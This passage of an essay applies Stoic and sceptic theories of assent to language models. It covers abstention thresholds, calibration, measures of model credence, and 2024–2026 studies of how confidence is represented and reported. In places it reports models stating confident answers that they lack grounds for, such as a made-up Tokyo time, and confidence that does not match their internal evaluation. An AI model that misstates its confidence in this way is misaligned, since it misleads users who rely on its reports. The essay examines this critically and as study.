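To support the Stoic reply that dreams lack real clarity, Lucullus points out that the poet Ennius, after a dream, wrote that Homer had *seemed* to stand before him, whereas nobody who has been for a walk with a neighbour says that he seemed to be walking. Cicero objects that the dream should be judged by how it struck Ennius while he was asleep, since nobody denies that people stop believing their dreams when they wake. While he was asleep, Ennius was as sure of Homer as he would have been awake. In a Roman tragedy, Iliona dreams that her dead son is calling to her, and begs him to stay and say it again.

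Cicero concludes that true and false impressions do not differ in the assent the mind gives them. This is a weaker claim than premise 4. Lucullus maintains that two impressions can receive the same assent and still be different, if the sleeper is in no state to notice the difference. Cicero needs the looser reading of "do not differ", on which it is enough that the person cannot tell the impressions apart at the time.

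The sceptics had another way to reach the stricter reading. The Stoics believed that gods send some dreams, so the sceptics argued that a god can presumably make a false impression persuasive. They then asked why he could not make one very close to the truth, then one that people can hardly distinguish from a true one, then one they cannot distinguish at all, and finally one that does not differ. Lucullus rejects this argument. He asks who granted that a god can do everything, or would do this if he could, and says the same steps would prove that wolves are dogs.

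### Chrysippus falls silent

This kind of argument is called a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap. In the standard version, a questioner asks whether three is few, then whether four is, and so on. No single step seems large enough to turn few into many, so a person who keeps answering "few" will end up calling ten thousand few. Chrysippus advised his students to stop answering a little before they reached the unclear cases, and to rest.

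Carneades told Chrysippus that he could rest, and even snore, but that someone would wake him and ask whether the number at which he had fallen silent becomes many when one is added. Chrysippus compared himself to a driver who reins in his horses before the edge of a cliff. Cicero objects that if Chrysippus stops before the cases become unclear, he stops at a clear one. Suppose nine and ten are both clearly few, but he goes quiet at ten. He is then withholding assent from something evident, while he forbids the sceptic to withhold it from obscure things.

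A sage must never accept a non-cognitive impression, but she can keep this rule while withholding assent from a few cognitive ones. If she falls silent at ten, she gives up one correct answer and avoids a wrong one further along. But this silence conflicts with another part of the Stoic theory. Lucullus says that the mind has to yield to a clear impression, as the pan of a balance sinks under a weight. If Chrysippus can withhold assent when the answer is clearly "few", the mind does not have to yield. Cicero asks why a wise man who can suspend judgement in a sorites could not do so everywhere. He adds that Panaetius, a leading Stoic, suspended judgement about divination, which his own teachers had thought certain.

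### How a sceptic could act

The Stoics' most practical objection was that a person who never assented could never act. In Hensley's example, someone sees a piece of cake and has the impression that it would be right to go after it. If she assents, she has an impulse, which moves her. Without assent, she would presumably stay where she was. Lucullus says that whoever does away with assent "abolishes all action out of life". He thinks doing away with assent also abolishes virtue, since nothing would be up to us.

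Arcesilaus answered with "the reasonable" (*to eulogon*). *Arcesilaus (c.316–c.240 BC)* (Barnes 1998) describes it as a standard for sceptical action, introduced because a sceptic too must live. According to Sextus (7.158), a person who suspends judgement about everything will choose and avoid things by this standard and will act rightly. The reports contain very little about what makes a choice reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this standard as part of a wider puzzle about how a man who only questioned others came to have doctrines of his own.

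About a century later, Carneades proposed that people act on the *persuasive impression* (*pithanon*), which seems true but may not be. Cicero's example is a wise man boarding a ship. He cannot have grasped that he will arrive, but he will sail if it seems likely, as it does when he is going only four miles, to Puteoli, in calm weather with a good helmsman and a reliable crew. The Stoic sage also acts on what seems likely whenever he sows a crop or marries. The sceptic can answer a question of duty in the same way, while admitting that he has nothing to go on when asked whether the number of the stars is even or odd.

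Sextus describes three levels:

- The impression is persuasive, meaning that it seems true when taken by itself.
- It is also *undiverted*, meaning that none of the person's other impressions pulls against it.
- It is also *tested*, meaning that she has examined it and the circumstances in which she had it.

Sextus illustrates the levels with a coil of rope. A man comes into a dark room, sees a coil on the floor, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. A merely persuasive impression is enough when he has to act quickly. Then he turns back and notices that the coil has not moved, which suggests it is not a snake. But snakes are sometimes stiff with cold in winter, so he prods it with a stick. It still does not move, and he concludes that it is a rope.

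How thoroughly a person should test an impression depends on the stakes and the time available. In a passage that Blackson quotes (7.184), Sextus compares this to questioning witnesses. People ask one witness in a small matter and several in a larger one, and in the most important matters they cross-examine each witness about what the others have said. Menelaus stopped at the second level when he refused to believe that he had met the real Helen. A person who insists on an undiverted impression will therefore sometimes reject a true one.

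It is uncertain whether Carneades meant any of this. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, asks whether the persuasive impression was only a debating move against the charge of inaction. Barnes (1998), in *Carneades (214–129 BC)*, notes that even his immediate followers disagreed about how it fitted with his scepticism. His pupil Clitomachus distinguished two senses of "withholding assent". In his view, a sceptic withholds absolute assent but can still say "yes" or "no" by following what is persuasive. Philo and Metrodorus thought Carneades let a wise man hold opinions, provided he understood that they were only opinions.

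Blackson tries to say what the two camps disagreed about. On one reading, Clitomachus denied that an impression's persuasiveness is evidence of its truth. Blackson thinks this is less radical than it sounds. If a witness tells me that something happened and I believe it, my evidence is what the witness said, and my finding it persuasive is not further evidence. On a stronger reading, Clitomachus denied that a person with a persuasive impression has any reason at all to think it true, which Blackson finds hard to believe.

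### Probability without knowledge

Cicero translated *pithanon* as *probabile*, the source of the English "probable". Many people today hold a position close to Carneades's. Pigliucci argues that people need only plausibility to act, and that Carneades's approach is easy to recast as Bayesianism, the view that people should use a rule of probability theory to adjust their confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. He keeps the word "knowledge" but makes it a matter of degree.

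A stricter version of the sceptics' view drops the word "knowledge" and holds that the most any speaker can offer is a claim with a calibrated probability attached. On this view, a listener who hears "1931, 90%" from a well-calibrated speaker has everything she needs to decide what to do, and learning that the speaker also *knew* the answer would tell her nothing more. The view suits language models because researchers can measure calibration on a batch of graded answers, but nobody has a test for whether an answer could not have been false.

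It also gives a clear rule for when to answer and when to say "I don't know". Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and silence scores 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.75, so the model should answer only when its confidence is higher than 75%. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. If a wrong answer loses *c* points instead of 3, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9. If there is no penalty for errors, the model should always guess. In Carneades's example of the witnesses, people likewise demand more evidence when more depends on the answer.

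The rule is only as reliable as the confidence figure it uses. The hypothetical model that dated the bridge to 1931 had four different confidence figures, and they do not all lead to the same decision.

| Figure for the answer 1931 | Expected score if the figure is correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 90% | +0.60 | Answer |
| Agreement combined with the model's own verdict, 79% | +0.16 | Answer |
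| Agreement across samples, 70% | −0.20 | Stay silent |
| Token probability, 60% | −0.60 | Stay silent |

If a model states 90% confidence on each of ten answers, its expected score is 6. If only six are right, the four wrong answers lose 3 points each and it scores 6 − 12 = −6, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by not answering. A model that puts 90% on the six right answers and 80% on the four wrong ones ranks them perfectly but still scores −6, because all ten are above the threshold. With a cut-off at 85%, it would have scored +6. A perfectly calibrated model that puts 60% on all ten never answers and scores 0. It avoids the loss but also misses six correct answers that it could have given with better discrimination.

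Chrysippus's early silence makes some sense here. If there is reason to think a model's confidence figures are slightly too high, the model could withhold an answer at 78% to be safe. If the 78% was accurate, it loses only 0.12 of a point by doing so.

### What a Stoic would find missing

To a Stoic, an answer that a model gives at 76% confidence may be a sensible bet, but it is still only an opinion. Calibration does not change this. A calibrated model gets about one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and because the wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the right ones, the figure does not give the Stoic the way to tell them apart that he wanted. This is the sceptics' premise 4, that a true impression can always be matched by a false one indistinguishable from it.

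A defender of probability can say that there is no certain way to tell true impressions from false ones, so there is no point in regretting the lack of one. Lucullus asks in reply how the sceptics can follow what *resembles* the truth if they have no mark by which to recognise the truth. The same objection can be raised against a language model's calibration figures. To produce them, somebody had to mark the model's answers right or wrong, which for questions about bridges meant finding out when the bridges really opened. If that person also had only probabilities, the figures compare one set of guesses with another.

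Cicero replies that sceptics accept that some things are true. They deny only that truth comes with a special mark, and they go by how things appear. This works reasonably well for the grader, because an answer key with a few mistakes is still useful and she can correct any entry as she learns more. But anyone who accepts this reply must also accept that a calibration score depends on someone being in a better position than the model was. The Stoic would call that position a grasp, at least when the grader has read the record of the opening in the archive, while the sceptic would call it a tested impression. Which of them is right makes little difference when marking a batch of answers.

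A story about the Stoic Sphaerus suggests a compromise. A king served him wax pomegranates, and when Sphaerus reached for one, the king announced that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus answered that he had assented only to there being good grounds for thinking them pomegranates. Pigliucci thinks this answer conceded the sceptics' point. It certainly conceded the point about action, since Sphaerus had acted on what was merely reasonable. But he still claimed to have grasped that the grounds were good. A model could similarly assert only that 1931 is 90% likely. That claim could still be true if the bridge turned out to have opened in 1934, but it would be false for the model that was right six times in ten, so the demand for something that could not have been false now applies to the percentage instead of the date.

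Lucullus also asks why a good man would accept torture rather than break a promise if he had grasped nothing that made keeping it his duty. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because people do risk their lives on things they think only likely, as Cicero's travellers did whenever they went to sea. The Stoic can more fairly object that judgements of probability should change with relevant evidence, whereas a wise person's convictions were supposed to be immovable by argument.

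### Levels and percentages

Carneades would also have found something missing, because his levels depend on what a person has done to check an impression, not on how probable it is. A ticket in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one prize has a 99.9% chance of losing before anyone has checked anything. A date that a historian has read off a damaged inscription and compared with two other records may be less likely to be right, despite far more checking. The levels are also only ranked. Nobody can say how much better a tested impression is than an undiverted one, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Finally, a persuasive impression has to seem true, while a probability well below a half can guide action. For example, someone can insure her house against fire without having the impression that it will burn down.

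Sextus (7.175) reports Carneades as saying that persuasive impressions are usually true, and that people rightly guide their judgements and actions by what usually holds. This is the closest Carneades comes to stating a frequency, and he gives no figure.

The bridge model's 90% doesn't show how far the model had checked the date, which Carneades would have asked about first. The model might have only recalled the date, gone on to compare 1931 with the engineer's lifetime, or confirmed it on the right page of the county archive. A user for whom the date matters a great deal would want to know which of these it did.

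## Whether a language model assents to anything

For the Stoics, opinion, grasp and firm knowledge are all kinds of assent. If a language model cannot assent, its answer that a bridge opened in 1931 is none of these, however reliable the model is about bridges. Some writers on AI hold that language models cannot assent. Others think certain models do have beliefs, and one group measures those beliefs with a quantity it calls assent.

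### What assent requires

A person assents by accepting the content of her impression, so the impression must have content that a sentence could express. A dog that sees a tree also has an impression, but on the usual reading of the Stoics it does not assent, because its impression has no such content. A language model answers in sentences, so it seems to meet this requirement easily, although some philosophers doubt that the sentences mean anything to the model.

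The acceptance must also be up to the person. The Stoics thought it could be, even though prior causes determine it. Chrysippus explained how with a comparison that Cicero reports in *On Fate*. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, an impression prompts the mind, but the person's character determines whether she accepts it. A Stoic who denied that models assent would therefore need a better reason than that a program does whatever its design and input make it do.

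Finally, the person must be able to withhold her assent, as Menelaus did when he met the real Helen. Assent can be automatic, so a model that answers at once, without writing out any reasoning, may still be assenting. But the model must have been able to arrive at 1931 and not accept it.

### The case that models do not judge

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a point, and training sets the probability of moving from one point to another. The graph is dense where people write often and in similar ways about a subject, and the walk tends to stay in those areas. A model can therefore seem to hold a steady view when only its token probabilities are stable. On this account, nothing in the model accepts true sentences and rejects false ones.

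The paper also denies that models can suspend judgement. People monitor their own uncertainty and sometimes decline to judge, whereas a model cannot monitor its uncertainty and must always produce an output. If it writes "I'm not sure", it is just producing another likely string of words. In Stoic terms, such a model has neither knowledge nor opinion. Giving it documents to consult would make its answers look more reliable without supplying the missing judgement.

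A model can write "I don't know" even though it has to produce some token, and a person who suspends judgement may also say so aloud. The important question is whether the model writes those words because of something inside it that reflects its chance of being wrong. Describing its output as a random walk does not settle that question. Human speech could be described as a series of tongue movements, each more or less likely given the last, and the description might be accurate without showing that speakers have no beliefs.

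DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames chatbots' unfounded confidence on the way companies train them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to DeVilling, raters like full and confident answers and mark down hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. In October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It gave the time to the minute, although it had no access to a clock, and took the answer back when the user pointed this out.

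DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A bullshitter does not care what is true, whereas a liar must keep track of the truth to hide it. A Stoic could say that the bullshitter asserts things without assenting to them. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs but still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge, because "Your package arrives Tuesday" implies that the speaker is in a position to say it.

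### Whether training can make a model aim at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that RLHF can give a model beliefs. They first reject an easier argument, that models must have beliefs because they plainly know things and knowing something involves believing it. People can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow without the snow knowing anything about wildlife. A model might likewise carry information without believing any of it.

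They grant that a model's inner states can represent the world and ask which of those states are beliefs. A belief is defective when it is false. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if she isn't, but someone who only imagines it has not. This difference is close to the Stoic distinction between entertaining an impression and accepting it.

A model that has only learned to predict text fails this test. Its inner states serve to predict the next token, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. So Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed and accurate picture of the world. Later training can change the purpose of these states. If raters reward truthful answers, training keeps the states that help to produce them, and being true becomes part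 of what those states are for. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text selected for its truth, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

DeVilling disagrees with Hofweber and colleagues largely about what raters reward, and each may be right about different questions. A rater who knows the capital of France will reward the true answer, but one who cannot check when an obscure bridge opened may well reward the confident one. Hofweber and colleagues concede that even careful raters reward what they *believe* to be true. This problem is smaller when a program checks a sum or runs code, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Taken strictly, Hofweber and colleagues' account allows a model to have beliefs about arithmetic but hardly any about obscure facts such as a bridge's opening date.

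### Measuring assent

To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues look at what it would reply to a question of the form "Is it the case that *p*?" The probability of "yes" is a natural start, but the model might agree in other words, such as "sure" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to *p*, and call the total *as*(*p*). The total for replies that dissent is *ds*(*p*). Some probability goes to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject, so they divide:

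*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

A model's *credence*, or degree of belief, in a claim is the probability of the replies that mean "yes" divided by the total probability of those that mean "yes" or "no". Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge opened in 1931, and the "yes" replies have a total probability of 0.60 and the "no" replies 0.15. The model's credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The calculation excludes the remaining 0.25, which belongs to replies that mean neither.

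This calculation leaves out the probability of "I can't tell", which may be the most important part for a Stoic. A second model might give "yes" 0.04, "no" 0.01 and "I can't tell" 0.95. Its credence would also be 0.80 (0.04/0.05), even though it has almost suspended judgement. The ratio shows which way a model leans when it answers "yes" or "no", but not how likely it is to give either answer. Hofweber and colleagues also define a simpler notion, in which a model "minimally assents" if the probability of "yes" is high enough. That notion distinguishes the two models and is closer to what the Stoics meant by assent.

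Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same ratio for a related reason. They see no good grounds for leaving out "perhaps", "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes to a claim just as "yes" and "no" do. But they do not know how to include them either, because nobody has a rule for combining a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure" so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, which they could not do if the hedges were part of the measure. This fairly defends the ratio as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, but it does not help with the model that mostly says "I can't tell".

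A model may also give "yes" a different probability when the same question is worded differently, as in "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between the two probabilities.

### What random sampling does to a stated figure

Keeling and Street separately argue that a single confidence figure stated by a model cannot directly reveal its credence, even if it has one. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. If the bridge model gives "90" a probability of 0.5, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.2, chance decides which of them the user sees.

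Asking the model many times and looking at the spread of figures might help, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses. Before drawing each token, the software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the *temperature*. Suppose the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", and "yes" is four times as likely at a temperature of 1. It is then sixteen times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2, so the assent ratio is 0.80, 0.94 or 0.67 for the same model and question. A belief should not depend on this setting. Keeling and Street suggest always using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, and drawing from the full range of tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reveal credences.

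The argument from the lottery has two weaknesses. People's reports also vary from one occasion to the next, as Keeling and Street accept, and nobody concludes that people have no degrees of confidence. The software can also take the most likely token every time, which removes chance. The stated figure might still not reflect a credence, and it is harder to settle whether the model has one at all. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that it does. Researchers can train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and it does better than chance. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also do this if the model had something like desires that happened to line up with the truth.

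The random draw matters more for the Stoic idea that assent is up to the agent. Suppose the bridge model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, and the software draws "no". The model's makeup explains why "no" was the less likely reply, but only the draw explains why it came up, so it is hard to call the reply the model's own dissent. If the software always takes the most likely token, the reply follows from the model and the question, as the cylinder's path follows from its shape and the push. So whether a reply is up to the model could depend on a setting that most users never see.

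### Conditions for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite this proposal as a reason not to rely on a single verbal report.

- *Accuracy*: states of this kind mostly match the truth on subjects that the system has had a chance to learn.
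- *Coherence*: they fit together, so that the system does not accept both a claim and its denial.
- *Uniformity*: the system represents truth in the same way across subjects, without one code for geography and another for sums.
- *Use*: the system draws on them in what it does.

The Stoics would not have made accuracy a condition of assent, since a fool whose opinions are nearly all false still assents to them. But a state must have some accuracy for an outside observer to recognise it as belief rather than something else, such as fantasy. The condition of use is closer to Stoic doctrine, because the Stoics thought that people act by assenting.

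Hofweber and colleagues explain why coherence matters to anything that aims at truth. Suppose that the bridge model's credences are 0.80 for "it opened in 1931" and 0.35 for the denial, which add up to more than 1. The sum of its squared errors is 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.1625 if the bridge did open in 1931, and 0.80² + 0.65² = 1.0625 if it did not. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, would give 0.151 and 1.051, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every case. Hofweber and colleagues treat incoherence as a fault in a believer, and do not take it to show that the model has no beliefs. The fault is also hard to diagnose, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to be rational or may have learned accurately from text that contradicts itself.

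Freedman and Toni tested something close to the condition of use. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each with four features rated low, medium or high, and name the feature that mattered most. From the choices on 400 problems for each theme, they estimated how much weight a model gave each feature. These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 further problems per theme, but the feature the model named matched the one indicated by the weights only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, the models almost never named border thickness as the feature that mattered most.

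So the choices followed fairly stable priorities, which the models reported only in part. Some of the mismatch may come from the estimated weights, which mispredicted one choice in five. Freedman and Toni use "superficial belief" to mean that a model behaves as if it had certain priorities, whatever is going on inside it. That is enough to count as belief for anyone who defines belief as a pattern of behaviour. The Stoics required an act of acceptance that explains the behaviour, and choices alone cannot show whether there was one.

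In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues published another test, KaBLE, whose 13,000 questions measure whether models can tell belief from knowledge when people talk about them. In some questions, a user says that she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even if her belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false, apparently because it tended to correct the belief instead of confirming that she held it. A reply from August 2026 found that the results depend on how the questions are phrased. This is unsurprising, since "Do I believe that?" can sound like a request to check the facts. KaBLE tests how well a model handles the words "believe" and "know", so neither passing nor failing it shows whether the model has beliefs. A small child, for example, accepts many things as true before she can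 use those words correctly.

### Having an answer and endorsing it

If assent is separate from impression, a mind can have an answer without endorsing it. Several studies from 2026 looked inside models for a similar separation.

Kumaran and colleagues, who found a confidence signal at the line break after an answer, tested whether the model's stated rating simply reflects the token probabilities that produced the answer or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. They interfered with the activity at the last token before the answer, which directly produces the answer's first word, and this had no effect on the rating. The same kinds of interference at the line break did affect it. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%.

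They also tested whether the model works out its rating only when it has to write one. When they blocked the position where the rating appears from drawing on the question and the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked it from drawing on the line break, about 21% changed. The model seems to retrieve an evaluation that it made before it reached the request for a rating, since it processes text in order and the line break comes before the request.

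This is the best evidence for something like assent in a language model, because producing the answer and evaluating it are partly separate processes. But a Stoic accepts an impression before asserting it, while the signal at the line break comes after the model has written its answer. One could treat the written answer as the impression and the evaluation as the assent, but then a chatbot may tell the user "1931" before it has accepted 1931. The evaluation can still affect what the model does next. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked models to check their answers and then correct them. The signal at the line break predicted which errors a model would detect, even after controlling for the model's stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct, which nothing in the model's visible behaviour predicted.

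### How the evaluation gets lost on the way out

A model can evaluate its answers and still state a confidence that has little to do with that evaluation. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of relatively small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 50 times to measure how often it was right, and trained a probe to predict this rate from the model's hidden activity. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being right. Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the second up to 85%.

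The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites, stayed below 0.04 throughout the model. Miao and Ungar then compared the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy using a different method. The similarity rose as high as +0.26 when the model only had to rate its chances of solving a problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem.

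Miao and Ungar call this fall "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked to do both tasks seems to have caused the reversal. The study also bears less directly on assent than it may appear to, because the models were predicting whether they *could* solve a problem and had no answer yet to accept or reject. This may be part of why Miao and Ungar found so little connection between confidence and accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues did find a connection when they had a larger model rate answers it had already given.

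*Wired for Overconfidence* examined models' confidence in answers they had already given. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation record with the right one and changed nothing else. Sometimes the model's confidence rose, as it should. In other cases it fell, meaning the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal connections were responsible. Cutting 3,000 of the more than half a million connections removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

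The researchers found much the same components with each set of questions, and these differed from the components that retrieve facts. They chose cases where the models were overconfident, so the circuit is probably only part of how these models rate answers. Correcting it too strongly made calibration worse again. The circuit works rather like a habit of saying yes, which recalls Görler's reading of weak assent as hasty assent. However, a hasty person is at least responding to the impression, whereas this circuit raises the stated confidence largely because the model has given an answer.

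Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reads these studies as evidence of a failed readout, in which the model has the information but its stated confidence does not reflect it. Cacioli's own tests of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, are consistent with this reading. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.554). The best probe of its hidden activity had an AUROC of 0.837.

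Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. The planned version failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, and so contained almost no examples of low confidence. With those questions included, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli treats this result as exploratory because it was not part of the original plan.

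In at least one model, stated confidence does reflect the internal evaluation, although the figures are too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of a forecasting model and found that the two ranked its forecasts equally well, but forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a different failure. Probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, while its stated confidence acted as a yes-or-no check on whether the result looked plausible. A yes-or-no check is closer to Stoic assent than a percentage is, but this one depended on how the result looked and missed the corrupted input behind it.

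These failures also affect the assent ratio. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the ratio measures "revealed" belief and would not work for a model that can lie, since they calculate it from what the model is likely to say. The same problem can arise without lying. If a circuit pushes the model towards "yes" whatever its own evaluation, the ratio will be high and will measure the circuit's influence.

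### Whether a model can hold back

The clearest test of the Stoic requirement is whether a model can have an answer and decline to give it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this in four stages. The researchers first measured the model's answer and confidence by making it choose one of four options, without letting it abstain. They then asked the same questions but let it abstain if no answer was clearly correct. In the third stage, they also altered the model's internal activity to change its confidence. In the fourth, they told it to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. They conclude that the model's confidence drives its decision whether to answer, and that it abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold.

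This counts against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a model cannot suspend judgement. The model had an answer in the first stage, and whether it gave that answer later depended on an internal state. A Stoic could still object that the experimenters offered the option to abstain and told the model when to use it, whereas a person can step back from an impression without being prompted. But people often fail to do so until someone asks whether they are sure, and the Stoics did not conclude that people lack the power to suspend judgement.

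Models may also fail to express doubt when they have the means to. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identified features in a small model, Qwen3-4B, that push its wording towards certainty or uncertainty. The researchers took cases where the model had sounded certain when it should have sounded uncertain, and strengthened twenty of the uncertainty features. At two and a half times their normal strength or more, this corrected about 94% of the cases.

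When a model evaluates an answer and the evaluation settles whether it gives that answer, the result can reasonably be called opinion, at least by anyone who judges assent by what it does. It is therefore too simple to say that models have neither knowledge nor opinion. The confidence a model states is a poor guide to whether this has happened. If the bridge model's evaluation of 1931 is low and it states 90% anyway, it resembles someone who says "definitely" while privately doubting it. The Stoics would not have counted that person as assenting to what she said.

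## The view that the assent that counts is the reader's

On one view, only the reader's assent matters. A model's statement, such as "1931, 90% confident", is an impression for the person who reads it. She can accept the date, reject it or leave the matter open, whether or not the model has accepted anything, and opinion or knowledge begins when she assents. The 90% is part of the impression too, so she has to judge that figure as well as the date.

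This view doesn't require settling whether models hold beliefs, but it assumes that somebody reads the answer. If one program passes the date to another program that schedules the bridge's inspection, there is no reader to assent.

### Examining an impression

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism around AD 100, recommends answering every harsh impression with the words "You are but an impression" and then testing it. The advice comes from the first chapter of his *Manual*, which the website page *Epictetus’ Stoicism* gives in English. His main test is whether the impression concerns something in our power. A man who feels that an insult has harmed him should notice that other people's remarks are not in his power, and conclude that the insult is nothing to him. This test doesn't help with the bridge's opening date, which is not in anyone's power now, but a reader can still follow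 Epictetus in treating a sentence that looks like a fact as only an appearance until it has been tested.

A passage from his *Discourses* (2.3), in George Long's translation on the website Perseids, is closer to her problem. A man asked Diogenes the Cynic for a letter of recommendation. Diogenes replied that anyone experienced in telling good men from bad would see at once which he was, and that even ten thousand letters would not show anyone else. By the same argument, a stated confidence of 90% is useless, because readers who can tell whether 1931 is right don't need the figure and other readers learn nothing from it.

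Diogenes overlooked a reader who cannot judge the stranger herself but knows from earlier letters how well Diogenes judges people. For her, the letter is evidence about the stranger. A chatbot user is in the same position if she knows how often the model has been right when it stated 90% confidence, but few users keep such a record.

In *The Discipline of Judgment in Care*, Eliopoulos (2026) applies the Stoic idea to AI in medicine, treating rational agency as "disciplined assent" and asking how doctors can preserve their judgement when software takes part in diagnosis. An explanation from the software may help a doctor decide, but Eliopoulos holds that it cannot take over the doctor's responsibility. A doctor who passes on a wrong diagnosis cannot excuse herself by pointing out that the program gave reasons. This is a sensible demand to make of a doctor, who is trained to examine the output,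 but it is harder to make of a patient who reads the same output at home.

### Testimony and instruments

When someone believes a date because a friend told her, philosophers call her source testimony. A chatbot may not be able to give testimony, because it may not mean anything by its words. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives three reasons for doubt. A speaker's words may not refer to anything unless the speaker has the right causal or social links to it. Meaning something may require an intention to communicate. And a speaker who follows a convention must have been able to do otherwise, but a program does what its design makes it do. Mallory accepts that, for reasons like these, chatbot output is literally meaningless.

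On Mallory's account, people who use chatbots play a game of make-believe in which the text on the screen is something a speaker has said, so those who take chatbots at their word need not be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his simple imitation of a psychotherapist. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. She had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for months, and if she had believed it was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

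Make-believe can teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but she learns where a real town is. Mallory argues that a pocket calculator works similarly. It does not know what numerals are, and its user has to treat the marks on its display as an answer to her question. She can learn from them because they reliably match correct arithmetic. A Ouija board supports the same kind of make-believe, but nothing connects its messages with the facts. Mallory calls what people get from chatbots "quasi-testimony".

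Accounts that treat a model simply as an instrument keep the appeal to reliability without the make-believe. Mallory quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who counts an instrument as reliable to the extent that it would tend to answer questions correctly. The two accounts are compatible, since make-believe explains how the marks come to mean something to the reader, and reliability explains why she can learn from them.

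How much a reader may trust an answer at the start depends partly on whether it is testimony or an instrument reading. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a long-running dispute about human testimony. Antireductionists hold that a hearer's belief is justified by default, whereas reductionists deny that testimony has this special standing. Hardly anyone would extend the default to a thermometer, whose user needs some reason to think it works. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people treat chatbots as "informants", speakers whose testimony they engage with, on matters of fact or analysis, but dismiss what chatbots report about their own inner states. If Mallory is right, readers who accept a chatbot's factual claims by default trust it more than they should.

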